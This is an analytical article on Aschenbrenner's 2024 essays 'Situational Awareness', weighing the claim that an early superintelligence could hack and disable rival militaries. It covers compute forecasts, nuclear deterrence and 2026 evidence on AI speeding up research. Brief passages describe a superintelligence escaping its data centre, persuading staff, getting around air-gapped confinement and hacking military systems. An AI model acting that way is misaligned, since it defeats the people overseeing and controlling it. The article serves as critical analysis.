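# The claim in "Situational Awareness" that superintelligence would let one state hack its rivals' militaries

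## The 2024 essays and the ideas they assume

In the essay series *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI systems would overtake human experts within a few years, and that the first state to control them would dominate every other state militarily. He thought such systems might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking their computers, and that a lead of only months might be enough. The claim combines forecasts about AI with older ideas about nuclear war, so a newcomer needs some vocabulary from both fields.

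### Aschenbrenner and his dismissal from OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19, according to a profile by Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. He did research in economics, and his essays later use growth models from that field. He then joined the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It collapsed in November 2022 along with Bankman-Fried's fraudulent exchange. In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined the new Superalignment team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The team's task was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The usual method at the time relied on human raters to judge a model's answers, which they cannot do when they do not understand the answers.

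OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that he was one of two researchers dismissed for allegedly leaking information. He gave his own version that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on the same day as the essays. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to human-level AI. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the company. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027–2028.

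Aschenbrenner believed that an earlier memo mattered more. He had written in it that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign states from stealing its models or research secrets. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to board members and received a formal warning for doing so. By his account, the company later told him that this warning was why he was being fired rather than warned again. He said OpenAI also objected to his telling outsiders that he expected the government to take over advanced AI development, a prediction that became a chapter of the essays.

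OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner lost his job because of the memo. A New York Times story, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), quotes company spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. In another part of the statement, quoted by CryptoSlate, she said that the company had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner arrived. This seems to conflict with his account, in which the incident came a few weeks after he wrote the memo as an employee. Either one side has the dates wrong or they mean different incidents. Both sides agree that the official ground for his dismissal was the leaking charge.

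When the essays appeared, Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm with money from the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund, also named Situational Awareness, bet on companies that supply chips, data centres and power to the AI industry. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund's assets grew past $20 billion before it lost roughly two-thirds of its value in July 2026. In November 2026 it still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI developer Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He therefore had a financial interest in part of what he predicted. Axios made this point in June 2024 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, which described him as "not a disinterested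 party".

### How the essays are arranged

The series runs to about 165 pages and, by Axios' count, 50,000 words. AI researchers already used the phrase "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Aschenbrenner applied it to people, writing that perhaps a few hundred, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He said his sources were public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

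| Part | First page | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | The race in San Francisco |
| I. From GPT-4 to AGI | 7 | Why human-level AI could arrive by 2027 |
| II. From AGI to Superintelligence | 46 | How AI could speed up AI research, and what would follow |
| IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster | 75 | Chips, data centres and electricity |
| IIIb. Lock Down the Labs | 89 | Protecting AI secrets from foreign spies |
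| IIIc. Superalignment | 105 | Controlling AI that is smarter than people |
| IIId. The Free World Must Prevail | 126 | Military power and the contest with China |
| IV. The Project | 141 | A government programme to build advanced AI |
| V. Parting Thoughts | 156 | What follows if the forecasts are right |

The chapters build on one another. Aschenbrenner extends pre-2024 trends and finds it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher. A laboratory could then run millions of copies of such a model to improve AI, and a decade of progress might take a year or less. This "intelligence explosion", a term the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965, would lead to superintelligence, probably before the end of the decade. If only one state had superintelligence, it would overwhelm its rivals, at first perhaps by hacking and later with weapons invented by billions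 of automated scientists. With so much at stake, the US government would not leave the work to private companies, and some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

The government project is the last step in Aschenbrenner's argument, but he expects it to start before superintelligence, as human-level AI arrives. In *IV. The Project* he imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He describes this as a prediction, not a recommendation, though the same chapter also defends it as the only sane choice.

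The military claim rests mainly on two chapters. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* spends most of its 28 pages on how fast AI could improve once it does its own research. Towards the end, Aschenbrenner lists what the resulting systems could provide, including a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage", working robots, faster science, an industrial boom and the power to overthrow the United States government. He refers the reader to a later chapter for the military case.

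In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that deals with war, Aschenbrenner considers two lengths of lead. With a lead of a few years, a state could use superintelligent researchers to push its weapons decades ahead of everyone else's. With a lead of only months, it would have little besides the new AI systems themselves, and hacking is first on his list of what those systems might do immediately. He argues that China could catch up by outbuilding the United States in electricity and by stealing its algorithms. He thinks a treaty to restrain the race would be unstable because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He wants the democracies to hold a lead of about two years and use part of it to work on safety. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China and other adversaries non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful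 benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

### AGI, superintelligence and effective compute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human. Aschenbrenner pictures it as a "drop-in remote worker", a program that a company could treat like a colleague working from home. His argument requires only a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher unaided. In the second chapter he describes that job as reading the literature, thinking of new ideas, writing and running experiments, interpreting the results and starting again. All of this happens on a computer, so the system would not need to do physical work.

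Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Aschenbrenner illustrates what that might feel like with AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in one game, which no expert had expected, helped it win. AlphaGo could only play Go, but a superintelligence would surprise experts in the same way in physics, programming and military planning too. Its owners could also run a great many copies, each thinking much faster than a person.

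Aschenbrenner forecasts when such systems might arrive by counting orders of magnitude, or "OOMs". The number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor, so a tenfold increase is one OOM, a 100-fold increase is two, and a threefold increase is about half of one. OOMs are convenient because successive increases can be added instead of multiplied.

He counts effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. If a laboratory finds a training method that gives the same result with a tenth of the computation, its existing chips can do what would earlier have taken ten times as many, so its effective compute rises by 1 OOM. If it also increases its hardware 100-fold, it gains another 2 OOMs, for a total of 3, or a factor of 1,000.

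Aschenbrenner first applies the method to the period between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, two of OpenAI's language models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the raw computation used in training grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 over those years, or about 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He adds 1 to 2 more for better algorithms. In his comparison, the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student over the same period. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected 2 to 3 OOMs from hardware and most likely about 2 from algorithms. His headline figure is a further 100,000-fold increase, or 5 OOMs, which he expected to bring a second jump in ability of similar size by the end of 2027.

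Aschenbrenner also counts "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it software tools or letting it reason step by step. He expects unhobbling to turn a chatbot into something closer to a co-worker. He concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", and that a shortage of new training text could slow the trend.

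A lead is how much earlier one state reaches a given level of AI than its rival. If the United States built superintelligence in January and China in July, the American lead would be six months. A lead of a given length matters more when AI is improving quickly, because the leader's systems are then much further ahead of its rival's.

### Decisive advantage and nuclear retaliation

A state has a decisive military advantage when it can defeat a rival's forces without suffering unacceptable losses. Superior strength is not enough, because a country that could destroy its neighbour's army in a week might well decide not to attack if the neighbour could still fire nuclear missiles at two of its cities. Most new weapons do not change such a balance by themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks a state that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but that falling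 behind in superintelligence would leave it helpless.

Anyone attacking a nuclear power must deal with its nuclear weapons. A disarming strike is a first attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive a first attack. If a country has 100 missiles in underground silos and 20 more on a submarine hidden at sea, an attack that destroyed every silo would still fail to disarm it if the submarine escaped, because those 20 missiles could devastate the attacker. Nuclear states therefore hide or move part of their forces, and an enemy who expects a second strike has good reason not to attack. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would likely let its owner "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent", which amounts to a disarming strike.

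An attacker might also prevent retaliation without damaging any missiles, by cutting every path along which a launch order could travel. The people and systems through which the order passes are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In the United States, satellites and radars watch for an attack, command centres assess the warning and pass it to the president, and the president's order travels as a coded message to crews in silos, submarines and bombers.

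Military engineers protect some of their most sensitive computers with an air gap, which means the computers are physically separated from outside networks, with no cable or radio link to them. A hacker on another continent cannot connect to such a computer and must find someone or something to carry malicious code inside, such as an employee with an infected memory stick or a supplier whose equipment was tampered with before delivery. This makes an attack harder but still possible. In his chapter on security, Aschenbrenner lists the infiltration of an air-gapped atomic weapons programme among the things that state intelligence agencies have already done.

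## What the essays say about hacking a rival's military

Aschenbrenner makes nearly all his claims about what superintelligent hackers could do to armed forces in just four sentences. These sentences differ in what the hackers attack, how much they disable and how far ahead their owner has to be, so quoting one in place of another can change the claim a good deal.

### Four claims of increasing strength

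The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest, with page numbers from the PDF edition.

| Page | Target | Damage | Lead assumed | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | "any undefended" military, election or television system | A break-in, with no stated effect | None given | None on the hacking; "quite possibly" on the coup it would serve |
| 129 | An adversary's military force | "cripple much of" it | One to three years, from the surrounding text | None in the sentence; a general caveat about the limits of science soon after |
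| 70 | "adversary militaries" | "deactivate" them | None given, but the superintelligence is "early" | "might", "perhaps" |
| 130 | "pre-superintelligence militaries" | "shut down", perhaps enough for a decisive advantage | Months | "if", "plausible", "perhaps", "could" |

The claim about undefended systems appears in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness, in a passage about a coup in the United States, with the plotter's own government as the target. Aschenbrenner argues that whoever controlled superintelligence could, without robots, hack such systems, persuade generals and voters, outcompete whole national economies, and pay someone in bitcoin to make a new bioweapon. In a later chapter he suggests that the plotter could be the head of a private AI company, who would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them.

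How strong the claim is depends on what Aschenbrenner means by "undefended". If he means the word in its ordinary sense, the claim is modest, since human hackers already break into systems that nobody protects. But he contrasts the new AI with "pre-superintelligence forces", so he may have meant any system without a superintelligence guarding it. Every military computer in the world would then count as undefended, and the claim would be among the strongest he makes.

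The war chapter of Situational Awareness forecasts that hacking will cripple "much of" an adversary's force. Aschenbrenner is describing a century of military progress compressed into less than ten years, and he has just discussed a lead of one to three years. By then the leader would also have robot armies and drone swarms, and Aschenbrenner expects weapons that nobody has yet imagined to matter more than any of these. Crippling "much of" a force would still leave some of it working. If an attack stopped nine-tenths of a rival's aircraft, ships and missile units, for example, the leader would have to deal with the remaining tenth, though in this scenario it would have other weapons to use.

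Aschenbrenner makes a bolder but more tentative claim when he writes that "perhaps some superhuman hacking scheme can deactivate adversary militaries". He means an early, purely "cognitive" superintelligence, which can think and use computers but has no robots. He gives no hint of what the scheme would be, and seems to be guessing that such a capable system would find one.

Aschenbrenner describes the greatest damage when he discusses the shortest lead, one of only months. If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might then give their owner a decisive advantage even before it had put them to wide use. He gives three examples: hacking that shuts down militaries, small drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader and official along with their families,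 and bioweapons that could target particular ethnic groups. He does not say whether any one of these would be enough or whether all three would be necessary.

He mostly hedges more as his claims get larger. He doesn't hedge about breaking into undefended systems, but he attaches four qualifications to the claim about shutting down whole militaries. Quoting that claim as a forecast overstates what he wrote. He repeats the point about a lead of months elsewhere with fewer qualifications, calling such a lead "potentially decisive in military conflict" in the chapter on a government project and saying much the same in the chapter on security. He doesn't explain in either place what the leader would do with those months. Only the sentence on page 130 connects a lead of that length with hacking.

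### Why the short lead depends on hacking

Aschenbrenner's argument hardly depends on hacking if the leading state is two years ahead. That state would have new weapons, an economy growing by tens of per cent a year, and robot factories that could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. It could defeat a rival even if hacking failed completely.

A lead of a few months is too short for most of this. Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics could cause a few years of delay. Even if AI researchers quickly solved the software problems, someone would have to test the machines in the physical world, where experiments run slower than in simulation, and build the first robots before robots could build factories. He also notes that biology may be harder to automate than AI research, so the intelligence explosion might come before the most extreme biological weapons. These points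 weaken two of his three examples for the short lead, because someone would have to manufacture a drone swarm and get it within range of its victims, or make a new pathogen in a laboratory.

The leader would already have most of what it needed for hacking: the model, the data centre and a connection to the outside world. Aschenbrenner estimates that a laboratory could run about a million copies of an automated researcher at 100 times human speed, so each copy would do nearly two years of human work in a week. The laboratory could set them to look for flaws in a rival's software on the day the model was ready.

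One of his footnotes fits poorly with this picture. In it, he expects states to have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters, the data centres that run it, before the enemy gains a "sufficient physical advantage" such as missile defence or drone swarms. That implies a period in which a state has superintelligence but its rivals can still do it serious harm. If the first superintelligences could shut down every opposing military by hacking, that period would be very short or would not exist. The most natural reading is that he sees hacking as a possible shortcut but expects physical weapons to settle the contest.

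He nonetheless relies on the short lead when he rejects a treaty. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. An AI agreement would lack that protection against cheating if a few months' head start were decisive. The comparison holds only if the leader can turn those months into military power, and hacking is the fastest way he describes to do that.

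### How he expects to defeat nuclear forces

In his passage on nuclear deterrents, Aschenbrenner relies on machines that someone would have to build. Better sensors would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines to locate, sabotage and "decapitate" the nuclear forces. In nuclear strategy, decapitation usually means killing or cutting off the leaders who can order a launch. Missile defences would stop whatever the enemy still fired, and robot factories might supply thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He assumes "a couple years of lead" for all this.

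Hacking is not on the list. At the end, in brackets, he gives "remotely deactivating all the nukes" as an example of the entirely new technologies he has left out. He does not say that hackers would do this, and his words could equally describe some unknown physical effect on the warheads. In a later chapter, he again separates hacking from an attack on nuclear weapons when he lists threats the United States might face. Adversaries would have superhuman hacking abilities, and they would also have stealthy drone swarms that could destroy the American nuclear deterrent in a first strike.

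Aschenbrenner's sentence about a lead of months comes directly after the passage on nuclear weapons but does not mention them. Read literally, shutting down a military includes shutting down its missile crews and the communications that carry their orders. Hacking would then have to do in months, with little help, what he had just said sensors, drones and interceptors would do over a couple of years. He may not have meant to claim that much. But if hacking cannot disable nuclear forces, the short lead is decisive only against countries that have no nuclear weapons or whose leaders would choose not to use them.

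### Hacking in the other chapters

Elsewhere, the series treats hacking mainly as a danger to the United States. In the chapter on controlling AI, Aschenbrenner imagines a superintelligence that copies itself out of its data centre and hacks the military. He warns that a system trained by trial and error to make money could learn to hack because hacking makes money. The chapter on a government project includes an AI that breaks into critical systems on its own among the frightening demonstrations that might persuade Washington to take over.

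He also writes in that chapter that the government's first priority should be to use superintelligence for protection, including against adversaries with superhuman hacking abilities, and to strengthen the computers of the armed forces, the government and critical infrastructure. So he believes a state can defend itself, at least if it has a superintelligence of its own. He does not discuss how well a state could defend itself with slightly weaker AI, which a rival a few months behind would have.

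Aschenbrenner comes closest to explaining how superintelligence might overcome good security when he discusses confining it. He wants laboratories to keep the first such systems in air-gapped data centres, but he expects that a true superintelligence could get around almost any security scheme. If he is right, air gaps would offer military computers little protection. However, a superintelligence trying to escape has an important advantage over an attacker in another country, because it is already inside the protected network and can study it, try to persuade the staff and look for a way out.

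### What he leaves out

Aschenbrenner never says how the attackers would gain access to a rival's military networks, including the air-gapped ones, or which systems they would attack. Losing an air-defence radar, a payroll database or the computer that aims a submarine's missiles would have very different effects. He also doesn't say how long the damage would last. An army that restored its computers after two days could still fight, unless the attackers had used that time to invade or to destroy its weapons.

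He also offers no past cyber operation as evidence that hacking can disable an armed force, although his chapter on security lists many operations by intelligence agencies and less capable hackers. They have broken into iPhones knowing only the phone number, gained access to nuclear power plants, tampered with computer hardware before delivery and stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He adds that states find dozens of "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker) a year, and that these take seven years on average to become known. A large stock of such flaws would be one plausible way to gain access to a rival's military systems, but he does not make that connection.

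The list is meant to show that AI laboratories need better protection from spies, and most of it concerns theft or surveillance. A spy can steal a file by succeeding once, but stopping an army requires breaking many different systems at about the same time and keeping them broken. The item closest to a military attack is the air-gapped weapons programme. It refers to Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran, though Aschenbrenner does not mention the damage.

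### The argument in five premises

Aschenbrenner does not set out the case for hacking step by step. Assembled from his scattered remarks, the argument that a lead of months would let a state defeat its rival in this way needs five premises:

1. A lead of months becomes a large gap in capability.
2. Early superintelligence is far better at hacking than any human.
3. Hacking of that quality can disable armed forces on a large scale.
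4. The rival can neither defend its computers nor retaliate.
5. The leading state controls its superintelligence and acts before the lead closes.

Hacking alone gives the leader a decisive military advantage if all five premises are true, but not if any one is false. Drones or bioweapons might still provide that advantage. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. Aschenbrenner offers no such figures, but a one-in-three chance would fit his word "plausible", and a government might well act on it.

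Aschenbrenner argues at length only for the growth in capability. He expects automated researchers to increase effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in a year. At an even pace, three months would bring 1.25 orders of magnitude, or roughly an 18-fold increase. He thinks the transition from fully automated AI researchers to vastly superhuman systems will most likely take a year, or at most a few years, but could take only a few months. A slower transition would make a lead of months much less valuable.

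In support of superhuman hacking, "Situational Awareness" predicts that superintelligence will find flaws in human-written code that are "too subtle for any human to notice". It also expects AI to improve unevenly, so that by the time a system can do every part of a researcher's job, it should already be well beyond human level in areas that are easier to train, such as programming. It says such a system could spend the equivalent of decades checking AI research code for bugs line by line. The same skill would help an attacker find bugs in someone else's code.

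"Situational Awareness" asserts, in the sentences in the table, that skilful hacking would disable a rival's armed forces, but it gives no argument for this. An argument would have to account for everything that distinguishes a military from a collection of computers, including soldiers who can carry on by hand or by radio when their screens go dark.

"Situational Awareness" compares the armies of states without superintelligence to a 19th-century brigade with horses and bayonets. The comparison suits a rival decades behind. But in the essay's account of a short lead, a rival a few months behind has roughly human-level AI, and it could run many copies to find and repair flaws in its own networks. Those copies might still lose to a much smarter system, but the essay never considers that contest. The only means it gives for preventing retaliation are the sensors, drones and interceptors it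 describes for the longer lead.

The premise about control conflicts with Aschenbrenner's own advice on safety. He thinks nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence reliably, and that a laboratory might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to work on the problem. A state with a three-month lead would fall behind if it took this advice. If it ignored the advice, it would be attacking a nuclear power with a system it might not control. Aschenbrenner would also prefer to keep early superintelligence in isolation and send out only its inventions. A superintelligence could perhaps hack this way, by writing malicious code in a sealed data centre for people to deliver, but it could not adapt as the defenders responded. He also thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the models from American laboratories, in which case the leading state might lose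 its lead overnight.

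## Whether a lead of months could be large enough

The argument that a lead of months could be enough assumes that a few months can produce a large gap in capability. At the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s, two countries three months apart would have had much the same systems. But Aschenbrenner thinks the pace would rise about tenfold once AI could do the work of AI researchers, and he begins by estimating how many of these automated researchers a laboratory could run.

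### How he counts 100 million researchers

The calculation is in a footnote to the Situational Awareness chapter on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects fleets equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia A100 GPUs, chips that run AI models, by 2027. He prices an hour on one A100 at about $1. In 2024 OpenAI charged about $0.03 for 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-4 Turbo, so $1 bought roughly 33,000 tokens. If more capable models cost about the same per token, 30 million A100s would produce around a trillion tokens an hour.

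To convert tokens into an equivalent number of human researchers, Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion tokens an hour divided by 6,000 is about 170 million, which he rounds up to 200 million researchers working day and night. He sets aside half the GPUs for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

The least certain figure is the 100 tokens a minute, which Aschenbrenner bases on the speed of a person's internal monologue. A model may need to write out far more reasoning than a person needs for the same problem. If it took 10,000 tokens to match one minute of a good researcher's thought, the fleet would equal a million researchers. That would still be thousands of times the few hundred he counts at a leading laboratory, and he says the exact numbers matter little.

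He also wants the copies to run fast. He cites the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that a laboratory can trade k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, it trades 125 copies for one that is 25 times faster. Since he assumes that models already run at five times human speed, he gets about a million researchers at roughly 100 times human speed. He seems to count the initial fivefold speed twice, because a copy that runs five times faster also uses tokens five times faster. His token budget would support about 160,000 of these fast copies. This matters little to his argument, because he goes on to assume that most of the extra effort is wasted.

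### Why he expects a tenfold speed-up

Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster. Human researchers had been improving algorithms by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so a laboratory could get about three times as much out of the same chips each year. Ten times that pace is 5 orders of magnitude a year, or a decade of progress in one year.

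He allows for so much waste because researchers have to test their ideas, and the automated ones would have no more chips for experiments than the people they replaced. Most might be left waiting for their experiments to finish. He considers this the most important objection, and he answers that automated researchers would use the chips at least ten times more efficiently. They could do more with small tests. For example, the original Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed only eight GPUs for a few days. He calculates that by the time of the intelligence explosion, a laboratory could train 100,000 models of GPT-4's size in a year. Automated researchers could also learn to predict how an experiment would turn out from its first 1%, and every gain in efficiency would free chips for more experiments.

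Aschenbrenner's most direct evidence for the factor of ten is an informal guess by colleagues at AI laboratories. They told him that avoiding bugs and worthless experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten, so the guess reaches ten only at the top of its range. He also notes that laboratories spend much of their computing power checking whether methods that work in small tests will work in large models. He suggests that a laboratory in a hurry could skip most of these checks and pursue only the biggest gains.

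Aschenbrenner heard the most compelling form of the objection from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, while perhaps a thousand people in the laboratories do most of the work on frontier algorithms. If extra researchers sped up progress so much, the academics ought to contribute more than they do. Bradbury thinks a lack of computing power holds them back.

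Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are comparably good, that until recently most did not study large language models, and that those who did could not see what the laboratories already knew. They also can't copy themselves or work at 100 times human speed. These are fair objections to Bradbury's example, but they don't settle whether his conclusion is right. If academics lack both the laboratories' knowledge and their chips, we can't tell from their small contribution which of the two matters more. Aschenbrenner's own counterexample doesn't settle it either. He mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI without making much faster progress, but the two companies differed in many other ways.

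By 2026 researchers were estimating how progress depends on labour. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes an Anthropic estimate that to double overall progress, the company would have to speed up its staff's work roughly 40-fold, about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood thinks a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and cites a forecasting model that implies about eightfold.

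If each further doubling of progress requires the same multiple of labour as the first, a tenfold speed-up would take about 200 times as much labour by Redwood's estimate, 1,000 times by the forecasting model's and 200,000 times by Anthropic's. Aschenbrenner's million-fold increase in labour exceeds all three, so his factor of ten is not absurd even on the most pessimistic estimate. But each doubling would probably require a larger multiple of labour as chips became scarcer relative to researchers. The estimates also assume that the same people work faster, which is worth more than adding people who may duplicate one another's work.

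### Tasks that resist automation, and ideas that get harder to find

A laboratory might also automate most of a researcher's job and get stuck on the rest. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their old speed, the whole job would go only 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, or to make people much faster at what is left. Aschenbrenner agrees with this reasoning but expects the bottleneck to cause a delay of only a couple of years, because an AI researcher's whole job happens on a computer. To allow for the delay, he sketches a slower timetable in which AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, three times or more in 2027–28, and ten times or more in 2028–29.

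Economists also object that ideas get harder to find. Each improvement in a technology usually takes more research than the last, so automated researchers might only maintain the old rate of progress, or speed it up briefly. Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation. At 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years. He guesses that research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold over four years. So ten times the effort produced a 100-fold improvement, which would let the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers. Each round of progress would then supply more researchers than the next round needed.

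This calculation attributes all of the progress to researchers, although the laboratories' stock of chips was also growing fast in those years. If experiments matter as much as Aschenbrenner says, the return on research effort alone must be lower, and perhaps too low for the explosion to sustain itself. But he also argues that jumping from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would bring several OOMs even if progress then slowed. That would be enough for a short lead, since the leader needs only one large gain that its rival has not yet made.

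### What three months would be worth

The table uses Aschenbrenner's figures to show how a three-month lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. It counts only progress from better algorithms, and the dates come from his slower timetable.

| Pace | When he expected it | OOMs a year | Value of a three-month lead | Same gain at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Before automation | 0.5 | 0.125 OOMs, or 1.3 times | 3 months |
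| 2 times | 2026–27 | 1 | 0.25 OOMs, or 1.8 times | 6 months |
| 3 times | 2027–28 | 1.5 | 0.375 OOMs, or 2.4 times | 9 months |
| 10 times | 2028–29 | 5 | 1.25 OOMs, or 18 times | 30 months |

Even at the fastest pace, 5 OOMs a year, a three-month lead would amount to 1.25 OOMs, a quarter of the jump that Aschenbrenner compares to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. It is hard to say whether that would separate "roughly human-level" AI from "substantially superhuman" AI, the gap he thinks mere months might open. A six-month lead would be half the jump, which is more convincing. For a three-month lead to match that, the explosion would have to go about twice as fast, or its gains would have to arrive in bursts.

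Aschenbrenner gives a reason to expect progress to come in bursts. A large training run took months in 2024, so he thinks a laboratory would do only a handful of them during an intelligence explosion and put several orders of magnitude of accumulated improvements into each. A state whose new model finished training shortly before its rival's could be far ahead for a few weeks and nearly level afterwards.

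A lead of months would also limit the time available for an attack. Suppose the United States has its first superintelligence on 1 January and China follows the same path three months behind. The Americans would have 90 days against a military without superintelligence to test the system, find ways into Chinese networks, prepare an attack, get the president to order it and carry it out. If testing took six weeks and the debate in the White House another four, they would have less than three weeks left. After 1 April the United States might still have the better system, but China would have a superintelligence to defend its computers, so Aschenbrenner's sentence about shutting down "pre-superintelligence militaries" would no longer apply.

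He is much more confident about longer leads. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the war chapter of Situational Awareness, he writes that a lead of one to three years could bring an advantage like the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991, and that a couple of years would mean "complete dominance". He also considers a very short lead dangerous for the leader. He expects that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through its intelligence explosion without stopping to make its systems safe, and that even a narrow win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory".

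### How much AI had sped up research by late 2026

When the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected that their timeline rested on assumptions needing more scrutiny. Two years later, the best outside evidence is close to what Aschenbrenner expected for 2026–27. Staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to headlines about the company's pace doubling. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

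The doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress is less certain than the headlines suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index mostly covers tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

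The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after spring 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but the pace did not then double again every few months. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that this model's jump in ability may have come from its larger size and so prove temporary. Given METR's finding about training compute, larger size is unlikely to explain the whole year's progress, though it could still explain part of this one model's gain.

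What happens next depends on whether the speed-up compounds, with better AI producing still better AI sooner. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it does, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though she calls that extrapolation naive. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that self-improving AI could be less than a year away. But the shortage of chips for experiments would worsen as researchers multiplied, so a laboratory could easily double its pace before the shortage became visible.

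By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But in September the company estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings for this estimate, and people still supervised the work. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, research and development would go at most 1.35 times as fast, so doubling its speed would also require AI to make people faster at the work they still lead. However, Claude's share had been below 1% in February, and a few more months of such growth would bring it near the level needed for a tenfold speed-up.

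Choosing what to try next is one of the tasks people still do. Anthropic tested Claude on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

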